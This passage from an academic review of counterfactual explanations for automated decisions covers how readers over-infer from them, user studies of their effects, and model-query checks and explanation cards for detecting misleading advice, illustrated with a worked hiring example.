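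Linguists disagree about why people perfect conditionals. Zevakhina and Prigorkina (2021), in *Conditional Perfection in promises and threats*, list four families of theories. Several build on Grice's idea that a speaker who knew of other conditions would have mentioned them. On another account, listeners treat the sentence as a complete answer to a question. If the applicant asked "What would have got me an invitation?", the employer's answer suggests that nothing else would have. If the applicant asked "Would another year have helped?", the same answer suggests nothing about the test. A rejection letter usually answers the broader question, so this account predicts that readers will often think only one change would have got them an invitation.

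The habit of hearing "if" as "only if" may be weaker than the lawn example suggests, and some applicants may not have it. Blochowiak (2019), in *Les fondements logiques de l'interprétation de la conditionnelle dans le raisonnement causal*, reports that experiments have not confirmed Geis and Zwicky's hypothesis.

Research on explainable AI has borrowed this theory but hardly tested it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, introduced Grice's maxims and implicature to the field. Hong and Roth used the maxims to design the altered questions in their study of language models, but they measured how well explanations helped people and models predict answers, not whether readers inferred anything from omissions. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), Xuan and colleagues found that readers infer things outside an explanation's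 scope, but this alone does not show that Grice's account explains why. Nobody seems to have tested whether people perfect the conditionals in counterfactual explanations.

The account makes testable predictions. If readers draw conclusions from what a cooperative speaker would have mentioned, they should draw fewer when they know that an algorithm picked the smallest change, or when the employer openly declines to discuss other features.

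### How much a counterfactual reveals about the model

Another way to study these beliefs is to ask what a reader could validly deduce. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, define when an explanation provides information about a model as a whole. They start with $\mathcal F$, the set of all models that the reader considers possible. The reader first learns the real model's output $f(x_0)$ for one person, $x_0$, and then receives an explanation. Each step rules out some of the possibilities:

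$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F:\ g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\ \text{the explanation is also valid for } g\}$$

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one model that the output had left open. This is a low bar, because the remaining models may still be able to do almost anything. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if it makes the set of possible models less flexible:

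$$R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}),\qquad R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal F}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g(x_i)$$

The quantity $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity. To compute it, one draws $n$ random records $x_i$, labels each $\sigma_i=+1$ or $-1$ by coin toss, and finds the model in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels. $R_n$ is the best model's agreement, averaged over many repetitions. It is high if the set has a matching model for almost every pattern of decisions, and zero if the set contains only one model.

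The results depend on whether the counterfactual is weak or strong. Write $c_f(x)$ for the model's decision on record $x$. A weak counterfactual is any record $x_C$ that gets the other decision, so that $c_f(x_C)\neq c_f(x_0)$. A strong counterfactual is the nearest such record, $x_C=x_0+v^*$, where

$$v^*\in\arg\min_v \lVert v\rVert\quad\text{such that}\quad c_f(x_0+v)\neq c_f(x_0)$$

The counterfactual guarantees that every record at a distance of less than $\lVert v^*\rVert$ from $x_0$ gets the same decision as $x_0$.

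| Counterfactual | What the reader knows about the model | Informative? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Only that it is continuous, or differentiable, or a decision tree of any depth | No, for every $n$ | Some model matches any $n$ random labels and the counterfactual too |
| Weak | It is a decision tree of depth at most $K$ | Yes, for $n\ge 2^K-1$ | The counterfactual uses up one of at most $2^K$ leaves |
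| Weak, with the model's score at $x_C$ | Its score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance | Yes, for $n\ge1$ | Records very close to $x_C$ must get the same decision as $x_C$ |
| Strong | Only that it is continuous, or differentiable, or a decision tree of any depth | Yes, for $n\ge1$ | Records very close to $x_0$ must get the same decision as $x_0$ |

A decision tree sorts cases through a series of tests on single features, and its depth is the largest number of tests it applies to any case. Suppose the job applicant believes that the employer's model is a decision tree with only one test. The model rejects the applicant with 3 years of experience and accepts the same record with 4 years. Only experience differs between the two records, so the test must be on experience, with a cut-off between 3 and 4 years. All five beliefs in the earlier table would then be true.

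If the model uses two questions, these conclusions no longer follow. It could invite everyone with at least 4 years of experience and anyone else with a mark of at least 8. This model also fits the explanation, but the mark affects some of its decisions. A reader may therefore reach false beliefs by reasoning validly from too simple a picture of the model. This account rivals Grice's because it doesn't require the reader to think about the speaker's intentions. Experiments could distinguish the two accounts by telling some participants that the model combines many features, and others that an algorithm chose the explanation.

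### What the nearest counterfactual rules out

Search algorithms normally return weak counterfactuals, because they look for a close record without proving that it is the closest. But even a strong counterfactual would reveal very little about the hiring applicant's test mark. One more year of experience is a change of one unit, so the counterfactual would guarantee only that no record less than one unit away brings an invitation. No other whole mark is that close, so the guarantee doesn't rule out an invitation with a different whole mark. If half marks were possible, it would rule out an invitation with 6.5. A mark of 8 would bring an invitation, but it is two units away, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

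The larger the change in the nearest counterfactual, the more smaller changes it rules out. Take an applicant with 1 year of experience, a mark of 6 and 2 years in the job, who scores 14. In the nearest counterfactual that brings an invitation, the applicant has three more years of experience. If the employer guarantees that this is the nearest, the applicant can deduce that a mark of 7 or 8 would not have been enough, and neither would one more year of experience with a mark of 7. But the applicant can't deduce whether a mark of 9 or 10 would have been enough. The guarantee also doesn't imply that the mark is irrelevant, since a mark of 8 with two more years of experience would bring an invitation.

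The guarantee also doesn't protect the applicant who moves to another firm. It covers the region around the applicant's present record, but the danger is near the recommended one. The record with 4 years of experience and 1 year in the job differs from the present record by two units, so it is outside the guaranteed region.

Despite these results, weak counterfactuals can be useful. Learning that 4 years of experience would have been enough helps the applicant, even if it does not reduce the complexity of any large set of models. Wachter and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a diverse set of counterfactuals would often be more informative than the single nearest one. Under Günther and colleagues' definition, uninformative explanations remain uninformative however many are combined, but together they can still help the applicant. If the employer adds that two more marks would also have been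 enough, the applicant stops believing that experience is the only route. The definition concerns what a reader can deduce about the model in general, while most applicants need to know only about a few records close to their own.

### Whether the provider is responsible

A provider could say in its defense that a counterfactual explanation is not meant to describe the whole model. It concerns one decision and one alternative, and the definition includes the clause about other variables. On this view, the employer is not to blame if an applicant wrongly infers that time in the job doesn't matter.

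Günther and colleagues anticipate this defence. They reply that explanation algorithms themselves examine the model's behaviour on other inputs, and that it may be impossible to judge such algorithms if each explanation is considered alone. This reply is persuasive for researchers who compare algorithms, but less effective against an employer that wanted to pass on only one fact.

A better reply is that providers can foresee what readers will infer. Wachter and colleagues warned in 2017 against treating an unchanged attribute as irrelevant. Unlike the applicant, the employer also knows how the model works or can run it. We ordinarily hold people responsible for more than the literal truth of their words. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb about a party and she answers that she has to work. If she does have to work but knows she is going anyway, she has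 not lied, but she may be guilty of misleading him.

The case against the provider is stronger when it chooses among several true explanations. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a landlord whose building burned quickly because its materials broke the fire regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had installed fountains along the walls instead of keeping furniture and books there. A model's decision may have thousands of counterfactuals, so a company can search for one that suits it. Barocas and colleagues add that a lender could base its explanation on whichever interest rate would earn it the most.

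Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should convey the core reasons for a decision even when nobody can act on them. This would help the 65-year-old, whose age was decisive. It would help the hiring applicant less, because the applicant's three features contribute 6 points each and there may be no core reasons among them. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh do not offer a method for finding the core reasons.

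Asher and colleagues instead start from what the person already believes. They argue that people ask for an explanation when a decision surprises them, so an adequate explanation must correct the belief that made it surprising. An applicant who thinks the employer ignores test marks needs to hear that two more marks would have been enough. "One more year of experience" would be just as true, but it would leave the false belief in place or even strengthen it. Asher and colleagues also require the explanation to reveal any prejudicial factor that affected the decision, whether or not the person suspected it.

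However, providers cannot foresee every change a person might make. A lender would need to know about a person's health, family and plans to predict which omitted features are likely to change, and Barocas and colleagues object that collecting this information would be a disaster for privacy. A company also cannot keep adding explanations without eventually revealing its model, which it may want to keep secret. But some changes are easy to predict. People often gain experience by changing jobs, so an employer whose model gives higher scores for more time in the current job can test the effect of changing jobs and mention the result.

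An employer that wants to keep its model secret could instead write that it considered other factors but will not disclose them. This would be more honest than saying nothing, and it should discourage the belief that nothing else matters. But it would not help an applicant with an offer from another firm, who needs to know that moving would lose them 3 points.

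## Experiments on what users believe and do

Theories of conversation and of conditionals predict that readers will draw conclusions about the features a counterfactual explanation leaves out, but not how many readers will do so or whether anyone will act unwisely as a result. Researchers have tried to find out in a few experiments, mostly with paid participants who judged decisions about imaginary people.

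### Stated and unspecified information

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan and colleagues distinguish explicated information, which is stated in an explanation, from unspecified information, which is not stated but which readers may infer. Readers can be right about one and wrong about the other, so the study tested their understanding of each separately.

The 200 participants lived in the UK and came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Four in five had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each saw four explanations, in random order, of a model's predictions that patients were at high or low risk of a chronic disease. One was a chart of how important each feature was to the model overall. Another was a decision surface, a map of how the prediction for one person changes with two of the features. The other two were a counterfactual and the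 model itself, printed as a decision tree or a formula. Each explanation concerned a different disease and patient so that participants could not combine what they learned.

One counterfactual explanation stated that the model would have predicted low risk for a patient if their glucose level had been 150 and their body mass index (BMI) 30. Participants then judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation. The first statement concerned information in the explanation. It might claim, for example, that a BMI of 30 would have been enough without any change in glucose, which Xuan and colleagues counted as false. The second concerned information the explanation did not specify, and claimed that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven features in this person's result. The correct answer was "impossible to infer".

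| Explanation | Right about stated information | Right about unspecified information |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the study's regression coefficients. Compared with the model itself, the log odds of a right answer about unspecified information were 0.53 higher for counterfactuals and 0.39 lower for feature importance. The 39% for counterfactuals corresponds to log odds of −0.45, so the log odds for feature importance are −0.45 − 0.53 − 0.39 = −1.37, or about 20%.

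Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature importance, but were less often misled by them. This counts against singling out counterfactuals as especially misleading. But counterfactuals still misled many participants, since 61% gave a definite answer that the explanation could not support. Picking one of the three answers at random would have been right 33% of the time.

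The advantage of counterfactuals may also be partly an effect of confusion, because "cannot infer" is a natural answer for a reader who is lost as well as the right one for a careful reader. On average, participants chose it for 1.9 of the eight statements. About 1.1 of those choices were correct (the sum of the table's last column), so participants also chose it for about one in five of the statements that the explanation did settle. Xuan and colleagues found that unconfident participants chose it only slightly more often than others, but this comparison between participants does not show whether counterfactuals in particular left people guessing.

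On the other hand, the 53% may understate how well people understood the counterfactuals. Readers can be certain that a BMI of 30 alone is insufficient only if the counterfactual gives the smallest change that works. Xuan and colleagues define counterfactuals that way, but a reader who took this one to be a change that works, though not necessarily the smallest, would be right to answer "cannot infer" and would be marked wrong.

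The study measures unsupported beliefs, which need not be false. Glucose was the most important feature in the logistic regression, so a participant who agreed that it was among the most influential may have been right for a poor reason. The statement also covers only the hiring applicant's possible belief that the omitted features are less important than the named ones. Nobody asked the participants whether the other five features could change freely, or whether changing them was another way to get a low-risk prediction.

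Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 72 for stated information and 67 for unspecified information, a small drop given how much worse the answers were. For stated information, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong, with every type of explanation. For unspecified information, people who were wrong tended to be more confident, though the difference was statistically significant only for feature importance and the model itself, not for counterfactuals or decision surfaces.

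Participants rated counterfactuals lowest of the four explanations on whether they were detailed enough, 0.8 points below feature importance on a seven-point scale. They may have inferred less from counterfactuals because they noticed the lack of detail and were more cautious.

Participants recognised the limits of explanations somewhat more often when the model was a logistic regression than when it was a decision tree. For counterfactuals, this is weak support for the idea that people infer too much when they imagine a simple model, because the regression coefficients imply almost no such difference for that type of explanation.

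### How readers fill the gaps

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about how they reach such conclusions. All had applied for a credit card, and none had formal training in machine learning. The interviews lasted 70 to 90 minutes and concerned an applicant called Alex. A neural network with six features had given Alex's request for a higher credit limit a score of 31.

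Participants saw three explanations of the score, one at a time: a chart of how much each feature had contributed, a counterfactual showing the smallest changes that would raise the score to 50, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. An ICE curve shows how the prediction for one person would change if a single feature varied. For each explanation, the interviewer asked the same four questions about Alex and asked how the participant had reached each answer.

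All nine understood what the counterfactual stated, including that Alex would have to make the changes together. But many also used it to answer questions it didn't give enough information to answer.

| Question | Assumption | Participants who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact on the score? | Those in the smallest set of changes | 7 of 9 |
| Did a feature's current value raise or lower the score? | If the feature has to increase, its current value must have lowered the score | 4 of 9 |
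| Would a further increase help? | The effect continues in the same direction | 1 of 9 |

The second assumption can be wrong, though it sounds reasonable. Suppose past applicants in the hiring example had an average of 2 years of experience, and none had more than 8. The applicant's 3 years then put them 2 points ahead of the average. Their experience has helped them, even though the counterfactual explanation recommends more of it.

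The third is the monotonicity assumption that would lead the hiring applicant to wait until they had 9 years of experience. Only one participant based this assumption on the counterfactual, but nine interviews are too few to estimate how common it is. The interviews are better evidence that people make these assumptions at all, and that they also make them from other explanations. All nine participants used the shape of the ICE curves to infer which features mattered most, but the curves do not show this.

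The interviewer then showed all three explanations together, which between them contained the answers to all four questions. But participants tended to rely on a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One participant had concluded from an ICE curve that Alex's number of loans had helped the score, and took the counterfactual as support because the number of loans was "not needed to increase in the smallest changes". The hiring applicant makes the same inference from omission in concluding that a mark of 6 is satisfactory.

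A chatbot that answered questions with further explanations did not reliably help either. One participant read about feature importance and still thought the features in the counterfactual were the important ones. The new explanation contained the right information but gave the participant no reason to doubt their interpretation of the counterfactual.

### A chatbot that states what an explanation cannot show

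Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi therefore built a second chatbot, which identifies what the user wants to know and checks whether the explanation on the screen can provide it. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and produces another type of explanation that does answer the question. For example, if a user looking at an ICE curve asks which feature is most important, the chatbot explains that the curve shows only the effect of varying one feature, then provides a chart of feature importance.

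The experiment had 316 participants, recruited through Prolific. Each saw either feature importance charts or ICE curves, so the experiment did not test counterfactuals. One group received only the explanation and a short description of it. A second also used a version of the chatbot that stated the limits but offered no other explanation, and a third used the full version. The chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. All participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. Six of the questions had no answer in the explanation, and the table shows how often participants recognised this.

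| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot states limits | Chatbot also gives another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These improvements were large and lasted at least until the chatbot was gone. Participants also got better at the questions the explanation could answer, so general scepticism does not explain the improvements. For feature importance, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4% with the full chatbot.

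However, the test favoured the chatbot, because the researchers had given it a list of common misreadings from their interviews and the test covered the same kinds of information. The chatbot groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, so some of the benefit may have come from spending longer with the explanations.

Among participants shown feature importance, those whose chatbot only stated the explanation's limits gave it lower ratings for sufficient detail than those who had no chatbot. The full version of the chatbot removed this effect. An employer that only says its explanation is incomplete may therefore leave applicants better informed but dissatisfied. The same treatment might well work for counterfactuals, since the interviews found similar mistakes about them, but this experiment did not test that.

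### Beliefs about causes in the world

The participants in these studies drew conclusions about a model. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people also draw conclusions about the world. They ran two experiments with 364 people in total, all native English speakers in the UK or Ireland.

In the first experiment, 93 participants advised a friend called Tom who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors that Tešić and Hahn chose because they relate to pay in different ways. A higher degree plausibly raises a salary, a penthouse apartment is more likely to result from a high salary, and an office plant has nothing to do with salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third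 group was told the same and received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with it to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary. The second rating measured causal belief, since someone can expect people who rent penthouses to earn more without thinking that Tom should rent one.

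Participants who received counterfactual explanations were more willing to recommend the factors than either of the other two groups ($p<0.001$), which did not differ detectably from each other. But the explanations did not detectably change how well participants expected the factors to predict salary, compared with the prediction alone ($p=0.36$). The explanations therefore seem to have made the factors look more like causes without making them look like better predictors. Recommendations for education and for the choice between the public and private sectors were already high and did not change significantly.

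The effect was small. Tešić and Hahn report an effect size of $\eta^2=0.03$, which means that the group a participant was in accounted for about 3% of the variation. The figure also reveals a weakness in the analysis. For the test they used, the usual formula is

$$\eta^2=\frac{H-k+1}{n-k}$$

where $H$ is the test statistic, $k$ the number of groups and $n$ the number of observations. For the recommendations, $H$ was 27 and $k$ was 3. The formula gives 0.03 if $n$ is 837, the number of ratings, but not if it is 93, the number of people. The test therefore seems to have treated the nine ratings from each person as independent. They probably weren't, since some people are readier than others to recommend anything, so the evidence is weaker than the $p$-values suggest.

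A second experiment repeated the first with 271 new participants and gave half of them a warning. Those among them who saw counterfactual explanations read that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with higher salaries may not cause them, and that the explanations describe only these correlations. Without the warning, the explanations again raised recommendations above those of people who knew only the prediction ($p=0.02$). The warning lowered these recommendations ($p=0.01$), and they no longer differed significantly from those of the prediction-only groups. Tešić and Hahn do not report an effect size for the warning.

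In pairwise comparisons in the preprint by Tešić and Hahn, participants who had read both the explanations and the warning still gave higher recommendations than those who had never heard of the AI system ($p<0.001$ against the group given no warning about correlation, $p=0.002$ against the group given one). Unlike in the first experiment, learning the prediction alone raised recommendations. The warning made no significant difference to people who had received only the prediction.

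Tešić and Hahn wrote the explanations themselves and did not train a model. If a model behaved as the explanations describe, buying an office plant would be good advice by the model standard and useless by the world standard. Participants who recommended the plant made a direct error about a named feature. A warning that correlation is not causation addresses that error, but the hiring applicant would not learn from it that moving to another firm lowers their score by 3 points.

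### Reapplying after a rejection

Using an explanation to plan a successful application is a harder test than recommending an office plant on a slider. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos studied whether people can do this in three experiments, reported in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025). Two of the three researchers had also worked on ROAR, the method for producing counterfactuals that remain valid when the model changes.

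They were interested in circumstances missing from the decision system's data. Suppose the hiring applicant's savings will last only six months, but the employer lets people retake the test after three. Gaining two more marks on the test would be far better for this applicant than another year of experience. The search doesn't account for the savings, so it still recommends the extra year.

In the experiments, participants acted as career counsellors for students whose applications for paid internships had failed. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills. The participant read the reason for the rejection and chose up to four courses, each adding a star in one skill. The student needed the new application to succeed and had to be ready as soon as possible, because they were struggling to pay rent and might have to drop out.

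The unknown circumstance was the three-semester course timetable. With some timetables, the student could follow the counterfactual in two semesters. With others, a necessary course came too late, so following the counterfactual took three, although another successful plan took only two. Neither the model that decided on applications nor the method that produced the explanations used the timetable.

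The first experiment compared counterfactuals with reason codes, which list the most important features in order, much as American lenders do, and here ranked the top three skills. The second experiment compared reason codes with feature attributions, shown as bars whose lengths gave each skill's relative importance. The third compared them with a pair of counterfactuals. Excluding people who failed attention checks, the experiments had 100, 100 and 102 participants. Everyone used both types of explanation in their experiment.

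| Experiment | Explanation | Successful applications | Semesters if timetable fits | Semesters if timetable clashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Feature attributions | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

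Applications succeeded at about the same rate with single counterfactuals as with reason codes, although Upadhyay and colleagues had expected a higher rate with counterfactuals. Successful plans took slightly less time with counterfactuals when the timetable fitted, but much more when it clashed ($|r|=0.61$, where 0.5 conventionally counts as large). In the clashing case, successful plans made with counterfactuals averaged 2.90 semesters. Since every successful plan took either two or three semesters, only about one in ten of these took two, compared with just over half of those made with reason codes.

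Most participants who saw a counterfactual followed it, although they had some reason to look for a quicker plan. Before the experiment, everyone had practised with a clashing timetable, and the software had prompted them to try again if their plan took three semesters. The payments also favoured taking a risk. A successful plan earned 1 cent if it took three semesters and 5 cents if it took two, so a quicker plan was worth trying if it had more than a one in five chance of success. But following the counterfactual was the safe choice, and a participant who cared more about the student's internship than about an extra 4 cents might reasonably have preferred it.

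Reason codes helped participants find substitutes. The model weighted the four skills at 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a course in the top skill came too late, two courses in the second would add 1.0, more than the 0.8 from the missing course. Participants did not know the weights, but they could see from the ranking which skill to try next. The bars in the second experiment gave them more information but led to slightly slower plans when the timetable clashed. Some participants saw how long the top bar was and waited for a course in that skill.

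The averages leave out failed applications, which matters more when the timetable clashes. In the first experiment, the comparison for clashing timetables excludes 18 of the 100 participants because they had no successful applications with one or both of the explanations. Success rates did not differ significantly between the two explanations under either timetable, so the quicker plans don't seem to have led to more rejections.

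The task also favored reason codes, because they gave the true order of the weights in a linear model and the student could improve every skill by taking a course. Real lists can be much less useful, since they may omit the direction of change or, as Cheon and colleagues found, name no feature that would be enough on its own.

In the first experiment, 74% of participants preferred counterfactuals, often because they were specific and gave exact numbers, even though a ranked list of three skills served them better. By contrast, participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues rated counterfactuals as insufficiently detailed, but they were comparing them with charts and entire models. Organisations that choose explanations by asking customers which they like may therefore choose ones that serve customers less well.

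### Two counterfactuals, and ranges of values

If a single counterfactual makes people overlook other routes, showing them a second one should help. In the third experiment, the success rate was 88.1% with two counterfactuals and 72.3% with reason codes. When the timetable allowed one of the two counterfactuals to be completed in two semesters, participants usually chose that one, and their successful plans took 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 with reason codes.

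But when neither counterfactual fitted the timetable, successful plans took 2.95 semesters on average, so only about one in twenty took two semesters, compared with nearly two thirds of successful plans based on reason codes. Reason codes led to more rejections, but if success rates with a clashing timetable were close to the overall rates, about 46% of all applications based on reason codes succeeded within two semesters, compared with 4% of those based on two counterfactuals.

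Many participants seem to have treated the two examples as the only possibilities. One believed that the omitted features offered no other route, writing that the student would risk eviction "no matter what", although a plan that took two semesters existed. By contrast, a participant in the first experiment objected that counterfactuals left "room for belief that there are other paths", even though there were seven successful combinations of courses.

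A second counterfactual is thus most useful if it suits the person's circumstances. An employer can't know everyone's circumstances, but it can choose alternatives that differ in how long they take. The job applicant would benefit more from "one more year of experience, or two more marks" than from two options that both require waiting.

Another remedy is to give ranges in place of single values. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues compared the two with 252 participants acting as loan applicants. They trained a model to approve or reject loans based on the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the amount and the term. Each participant received either single values or ranges that would have led to approval, presented as numbers, sentences or a picture. Participants then answered twelve questions designed to test whether they understood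 the decisions well enough to act on them.

People who received ranges understood the system better, felt they understood it better, and gave more confident answers. Whether the explanation was numerical, verbal or visual did not significantly affect understanding, but it did affect how long people took. People who felt they understood more, or who answered more confidently, also tended to score higher. This looks more reassuring than the confident mistakes in the study by Xuan and colleagues, but those mistakes were about information that the explanations did not contain. VanNostrand and colleagues also measured confidence differently, by how often participants chose the more extreme answers on a scale.

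Ranges contain more information than single values, so the improvement is not surprising. In the hiring model, they could prevent some false beliefs. An employer could write that it would invite anyone with 4 to 8 years of experience, a mark of 6 to 10 and at least 2 years in the current job. The lowest score within these limits is 8 + 6 + 6 = 20, so the statement is true. It would keep the applicant from waiting until they had 9 years of experience, and from moving to another firm.

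The range would not tell readers that a mark of 8 is enough with 3 years of experience, because that record lies outside it. Readers could also mistake the limits of the range for requirements. Someone with 5 years of experience, a mark of 5 and 2 years in the job scores 21 and gets an invitation, although the mark is below the stated minimum. The experiment compared ranges with single values, so it doesn't show whether people make this new mistake.

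### Direct and indirect errors in the same experiment

None of these studies compares direct with indirect errors. Tešić and Hahn studied advice to change features that have no effect on the real outcome, which is a direct error by the world standard. Xuan and colleagues studied beliefs about how the omitted features compare with the named ones, and Upadhyay and colleagues studied plans that overlook other routes. The counterfactuals in these last two studies were valid, so the errors were indirect. The three studies also measured different things: a few points on a scale of recommendations, a percentage of wrong answers and half a semester of delay. We therefore can't use their results to tell which kind of error is more common or does more harm.

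The studies also don't trace a false belief through to an action. Xuan and colleagues did not ask participants to act on the explanations. Upadhyay and colleagues recorded what participants did, but learned about their beliefs only from short written comments, so they could not separate those who believed that no quicker plan existed from those who suspected one did but didn't want to take the risk. Their participants also spent only minutes planning courses that would take a real student a year, and a wrong choice cost them a few cents.

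Suppose one applicant in the hiring model receives the false explanation that one more mark would have been enough, gains the mark, and scores 19. Another receives the true explanation about one more year of experience, gets it by moving to another firm, and scores 17. Both are rejected again, but the second applicant is further from an invitation. How often each case happens depends on how many people follow the false advice and how many change jobs after receiving the true advice. A direct comparison would need both numbers, and no experiment described here measured both.

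## Detecting misleading counterfactual explanations

An employer can find out that its advice is misleading before any rejected applicant acts on it, by running the model on altered records. Four checks use the model's decisions:

1. Run the model at the counterfactual. If the decision stays the same, the explanation is invalid and the other checks are unnecessary.
2. Move each named feature further in the recommended direction, step by step, as far as a person could realistically take it.
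3. Go back to the counterfactual and vary the omitted features within realistic limits.
4. Look for other changes of similar cost that also bring the favourable decision.

The table applies them to the hiring applicant with 3 years of experience, a mark of 6 and 2 years in the job, who learns that one more year of experience would have been enough.

| Check | Change tried | Score | Invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
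| 1 | 4 years of experience | 20 | yes |
| 2 | 5 to 8 years of experience | 22 to 28 | yes |
| 2 | 9 years | 18 | no |
| 2 | 10 to 12 years | 20 to 24 | yes |
| 3 | 4 years, and a mark of 5 | 19 | no |
| 3 | 4 years, and a mark of 7 | 21 | yes |
| 3 | 4 years, and 1 year in the job | 17 | no |
| 3 | 4 years, and 3 years in the job | 20 | yes |
| 4 | 3 years, and a mark of 8 | 20 | yes |

The second check reveals the overshoot at 9 years, the third the loss from changing jobs, and the fourth the route through the test. The explanation passes the first check, so an employer that tests only validity would send it as it is.

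The second check can miss the overshoot if the steps are too large. In steps of two years, the employer would try 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, all of which bring an invitation.

The third check depends on which changes the employer considers realistic. Time in a job normally only increases, so an employer might try 2 and 3 years and conclude that this feature is safe. To think of trying 1 year, someone has to ask how people gain experience. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues similarly suggested calculating the effect of a change in income together with changes in career, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic situation. The employer could test a few complete scenarios, such as an applicant who moves to another firm, or one who stays and does slightly worse on a repeat of the test.

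Varying one omitted feature at a time can also miss harmful combinations. Suppose the employer recommends 6 years of experience to leave a margin. The applicant would still get an invitation after changing jobs (21 points) or after losing two marks (22 points), but not after both (19 points).

### Access and cost

All four checks use the model's decisions and not its formula, so an outside auditor could run them. A rejected applicant usually can't, because each application reveals only one decision. The third check also requires knowledge of how people's circumstances change, and the fourth requires a measure of cost.

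The number of runs depends mostly on how many combinations the employer tries. The table compares the hiring model with a 21-feature model, for an explanation that names one feature. The third check uses two other values of each omitted feature, and the fourth covers only increases.

| Check | 3 features | 21 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The counterfactual | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Eight further values of the named feature | 8 | 8 |
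| 3. Omitted features, one at a time | 4 | 40 |
| 3. Omitted features, every combination | 8 | about 3.5 billion |
| 4. Changes of up to two units in total | 9 | 252 |
| 4. Changes of up to five units in total | 55 | 65,779 |

With $d$ omitted features and three values of each, there are $3^d$ combinations, so trying them all soon becomes impossible as $d$ grows. The employer can instead draw combinations at random. If 300 random records within the realistic limits all keep the favourable decision, the employer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such records lose it, because $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$. The required sample size doesn't grow with the number of features. But the remaining 1% could contain the combination that people reach by changing jobs, so the employer should draw records in proportion to how often people end up with them.

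Günther and colleagues proved in 2025 that a region where every record gets the same decision is informative even if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree of some depth. A region where almost every record gets the same decision tells that reader nothing comparable, because a deep enough tree can match any finite set of random labels inside the region and still give 99% of it the same decision. They proved this for regions around the original record, but the same reasoning applies around a counterfactual. An employer that can inspect its model may therefore be able to offer a guarantee that sampling cannot.

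### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers do this work and give readers the results. An explanation card contains the usual explanation, the conditions under which it holds, and plain instructions for interpreting it. Providers would become responsible for stating what readers may conclude, which readers previously had to work out themselves.

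In one example, a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000 applies for a loan. The bank refuses and suggests raising her balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. By then her age and income will have changed too, although the explanation covered only her balance. She is assuming that extra savings or income won't hurt her application, and that the advice will still hold when other features change. She may also assume that similar applicants would receive the same advice.

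Günther and colleagues turn these assumptions into three definitions. Let $f$ be the model's score, $t$ the score needed, $x_0$ the person's record and $x_C$ the counterfactual. Monotonicity concerns a set $\mathbb X$ of favourable records that includes $x_C$. The set is monotonically increasing in feature $j$ if

$$f(x+\lambda e_j)\ \ge\ t\qquad\text{for all }x\in\mathbb X\text{ and all }\lambda\ge 0$$

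where $x+\lambda e_j$ is the record $x$ with feature $j$ raised by $\lambda$. If $\mathbb X$ contains just the hiring applicant's counterfactual, it is monotonically increasing in the mark and in years in the job. It is not monotonically increasing in experience, because $\lambda=5$ leads to 9 years and a score of 18.

A counterfactual is stable if there are lower limits $l$ and upper limits $u$, one pair for each feature, such that

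$$l<x_C<u\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x)\ge t\ \text{ for all } l<x<u$$

The limits enclose a box around the counterfactual, and some of them may be infinite. If the hiring features can take any value, the applicant's counterfactual has no such box, because its score is exactly 20 and even slightly less experience leads to rejection. If the features must be whole numbers, the box contains the records with 4 to 8 years of experience, a mark of at least 6 and at least 2 years in the job.

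The last definition, stability around the input, concerns other people who start from a similar position. It requires a box around the original record such that

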